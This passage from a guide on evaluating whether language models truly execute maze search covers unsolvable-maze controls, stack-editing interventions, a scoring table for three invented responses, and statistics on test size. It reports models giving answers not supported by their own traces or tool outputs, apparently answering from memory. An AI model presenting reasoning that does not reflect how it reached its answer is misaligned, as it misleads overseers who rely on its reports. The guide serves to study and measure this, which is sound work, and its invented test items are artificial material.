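Unsolvable mazes should look like solvable ones, so that a model can't identify them from surface features. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) creates such mazes by blocking a junction on the route through a solvable maze, then using breadth-first search to confirm that no detour remains.

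A model's score on unsolvable mazes means little without a count of the solvable mazes it labels unsolvable, because a model that labels every difficult maze unsolvable would get a perfect score. In one small test by Rodríguez Salgado, a model correctly identified all three unsolvable mazes but also labeled a maze with a 41-step route unsolvable.

### Editing the stack halfway

If the path depends on the written stack, deleting (3,2) from it after step 8 of the 4×4 run should shorten the path from 9 moves to 5. Xin's experiment with letters in boxes is the closest published precedent for this kind of edit.

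The edit contradicts earlier lines, which show (3,2) going onto the stack, and that contradiction alone might change the model's answer. A control edit instead deletes the copy of (2,0) just below (3,2). This contradicts the earlier lines just as much but leaves the path at 9 moves. If the model uses its stack, only the first edit should change the answer.

The cut has to come before any statement of the path or its length. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a flaw in many experiments that corrupt written steps. When the text ended with an explicit answer, open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters tended to repeat that answer rather than work it out again from the steps. An experimenter who changes the steps but leaves the answer in place may wrongly conclude that the steps never mattered.

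A reasoning model may search in hidden text first and then write a clean run for the user, so editing the visible run doesn't change the original search. The edit works best when hidden reasoning is switched off and the service lets testers supply the beginning of the answer.

### Scoring three responses

Suppose three models get the 4×4 grid and the usual depth-first instructions. Each of these invented responses contains a full stack on every line.

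Response A pushes neighbors in the order down, left, up, right. After the first step, its stack is (2,0), (0,0), (1,1), with the top of the stack on the right. The search goes right and then over the top, and returns a 5-move path.

Response B is correct until step 7, where it removes (3,0) but does not push (2,0). It therefore takes (3,2) next, one step early, and continues correctly to the 9-move path.

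Response C writes all twelve steps without a mistake and then gives the 5-move path over the top.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid path | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer (same path as the reference) | no | yes | no |
| Legal trace | yes | no | yes |
| Exact trace | no | no | yes |
| Step of first error | 1 | 7 | none |
| Path follows from the model's own trace | yes | yes | no |

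A grader who compares only the answer with the reference would pass B and fail the others, even though B's trace contains a mistake. The test should count B separately, as a correct answer with a faulty trace.

A program can easily compute the last row of the table by following the parents in the model's own trace from the goal to the start and comparing the result with the path the model gave. Responses then fall into four groups, depending on whether the two paths match and whether the answer is correct. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) used a similar classification for models that answered questions about software using file-reading tools. An answer counted as supported if every name, file path and number in it had appeared in a tool's output. The table gives percentages of responses under the default prompt.

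| Model | Correct, supported | Correct, unsupported | Wrong, supported | Wrong, unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.4 | 7.5 | 48.4 | 40.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0 | 48.8 | 1.6 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.0 | 49.7 | 0.0 | 50.3 |

The two larger models were right about half the time, but by this measure none of their correct answers were supported by the files. Elkoussy and Perez think the models answered from memory, which fits the lower accuracy for less popular software. The measure is rough. A refusal counts as supported because it names nothing, and a second check by a language model agreed with the first hardly more often than chance. Search can be measured more precisely because a program can determine exactly which path a trace supports.

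One early mistake makes the whole trace fail an exact match, so a single pass/fail score doesn't show how much the model got right. Elkoussy and Perez score the order of actions, their number and their details separately. For search, the useful categories to score are the cell removed, its neighbours, the new stack and the visited set. The grader can check each line against the model's previous line to avoid counting an earlier mistake again.

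### How many mazes

For a score p on n independent mazes, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 50% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is about ±14 percentage points with 50 mazes, ±7 with 200 and ±5 with 400. Two hundred mazes is a reasonable minimum for each version of the test. Each case should use a different map, because several start and goal pairs on the same map aren't independent.

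The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%, where it gives an interval of almost no width. The Wilson interval, which Thushalika and colleagues use, avoids this problem. If all 200 of a model's traces are exact, the Wilson interval is 98.1% to 100%.

Using the same mazes in every version makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a model solves 30 of 200 mazes only with the original names and 10 only with new names. Its accuracy is then 10 points higher with the original names, with an interval of about ±6 points. With two separate sets of 200 mazes, the interval would be about ±10 points, too wide to be sure that the names mattered.

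The test has nine versions (the basic task, new names, the altered rule, a correct example, a misleading example, unsolvable mazes, the two edits and a version with no set format), which makes 1,800 runs for each model, algorithm and maze size. It is best to start with small mazes. A model that writes 60% of 12-step traces exactly gets about 96% of steps right, and at that rate almost every trace on a large maze would fail.

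### Harmless deviations and forced formats

Exact matching can penalize differences that don't matter. In one of Marinov and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly found that a program computed a remainder with a divisor of zero, but it got no credit because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. Elkoussy and Perez found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave correct answers 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its actions. Some order violations came from models that grouped several actions into one step.

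Testers can remove some of this by ignoring details such as step numbers and the order in which the visited set is written when they compare traces. They should report legal traces as well as exact ones. They can also restart the reference program from the state after a model's first error. In response B, the program still reaches the 9-move path, so the missed push was harmless on this maze.

The required format is a more serious problem, because copying a stack and a visited set on every line causes mistakes that a model might avoid if it kept its own notes. Gemini's final values were near-perfect and its traces mostly inexact, but those scores alone don't show whether it used another method or executed the programs well and made mistakes in writing everything down.

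Testers can also give the model the same mazes and rules but let it work in any format before giving the path. If it returns the correct 9-move paths this way but fails when it has to write the full state, the required format causes at least some of the failures. A second format that records only changes to the stack would show whether copying the full state is the problem. Success without a set format is weaker evidence of execution, since a model can find an exact depth-first path without keeping a stack, but this version keeps testers from mistaking clerical errors for an inability to follow the search.

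### From results to conclusions

Testers should read the table from the top, because a failure in an early row makes the later ones hard to interpret.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Many errors on single steps from a correct state | The model can't read the maze or the notation reliably, and longer runs say little about search |
| Valid paths, but short ones where the search requires detours | The model solves the maze by another method |
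| Correct paths only for some neighbour orders | The model uses a habitual order |
| Correct paths in free format, faulty traces in the set format | The format causes errors, or the model finds the path without a stack |
| Exact traces with coordinates, many errors with new names or shuffled links | The model depends on the presentation, and single-step questions can show whether lookups are the cause |
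| Exact traces for the ordinary search, failure under the altered rule | The model reproduces a familiar pattern |
| 7-move paths after the misleading example, where the rules require 9 | The model copies the example |
| Unsolvable mazes recognised, with many false alarms | The model gives up on difficult mazes |
| Exact traces throughout, but neither edit changes the path | The model can write the run, but its answer doesn't depend on the stack |
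| Accurate steps throughout, with first errors appearing only in longer runs | The model executes the search up to a limited length |
| Exact traces under every order, name and rule, and only the edit that matters changes the path | The model executes the search in context, at the sizes tested |
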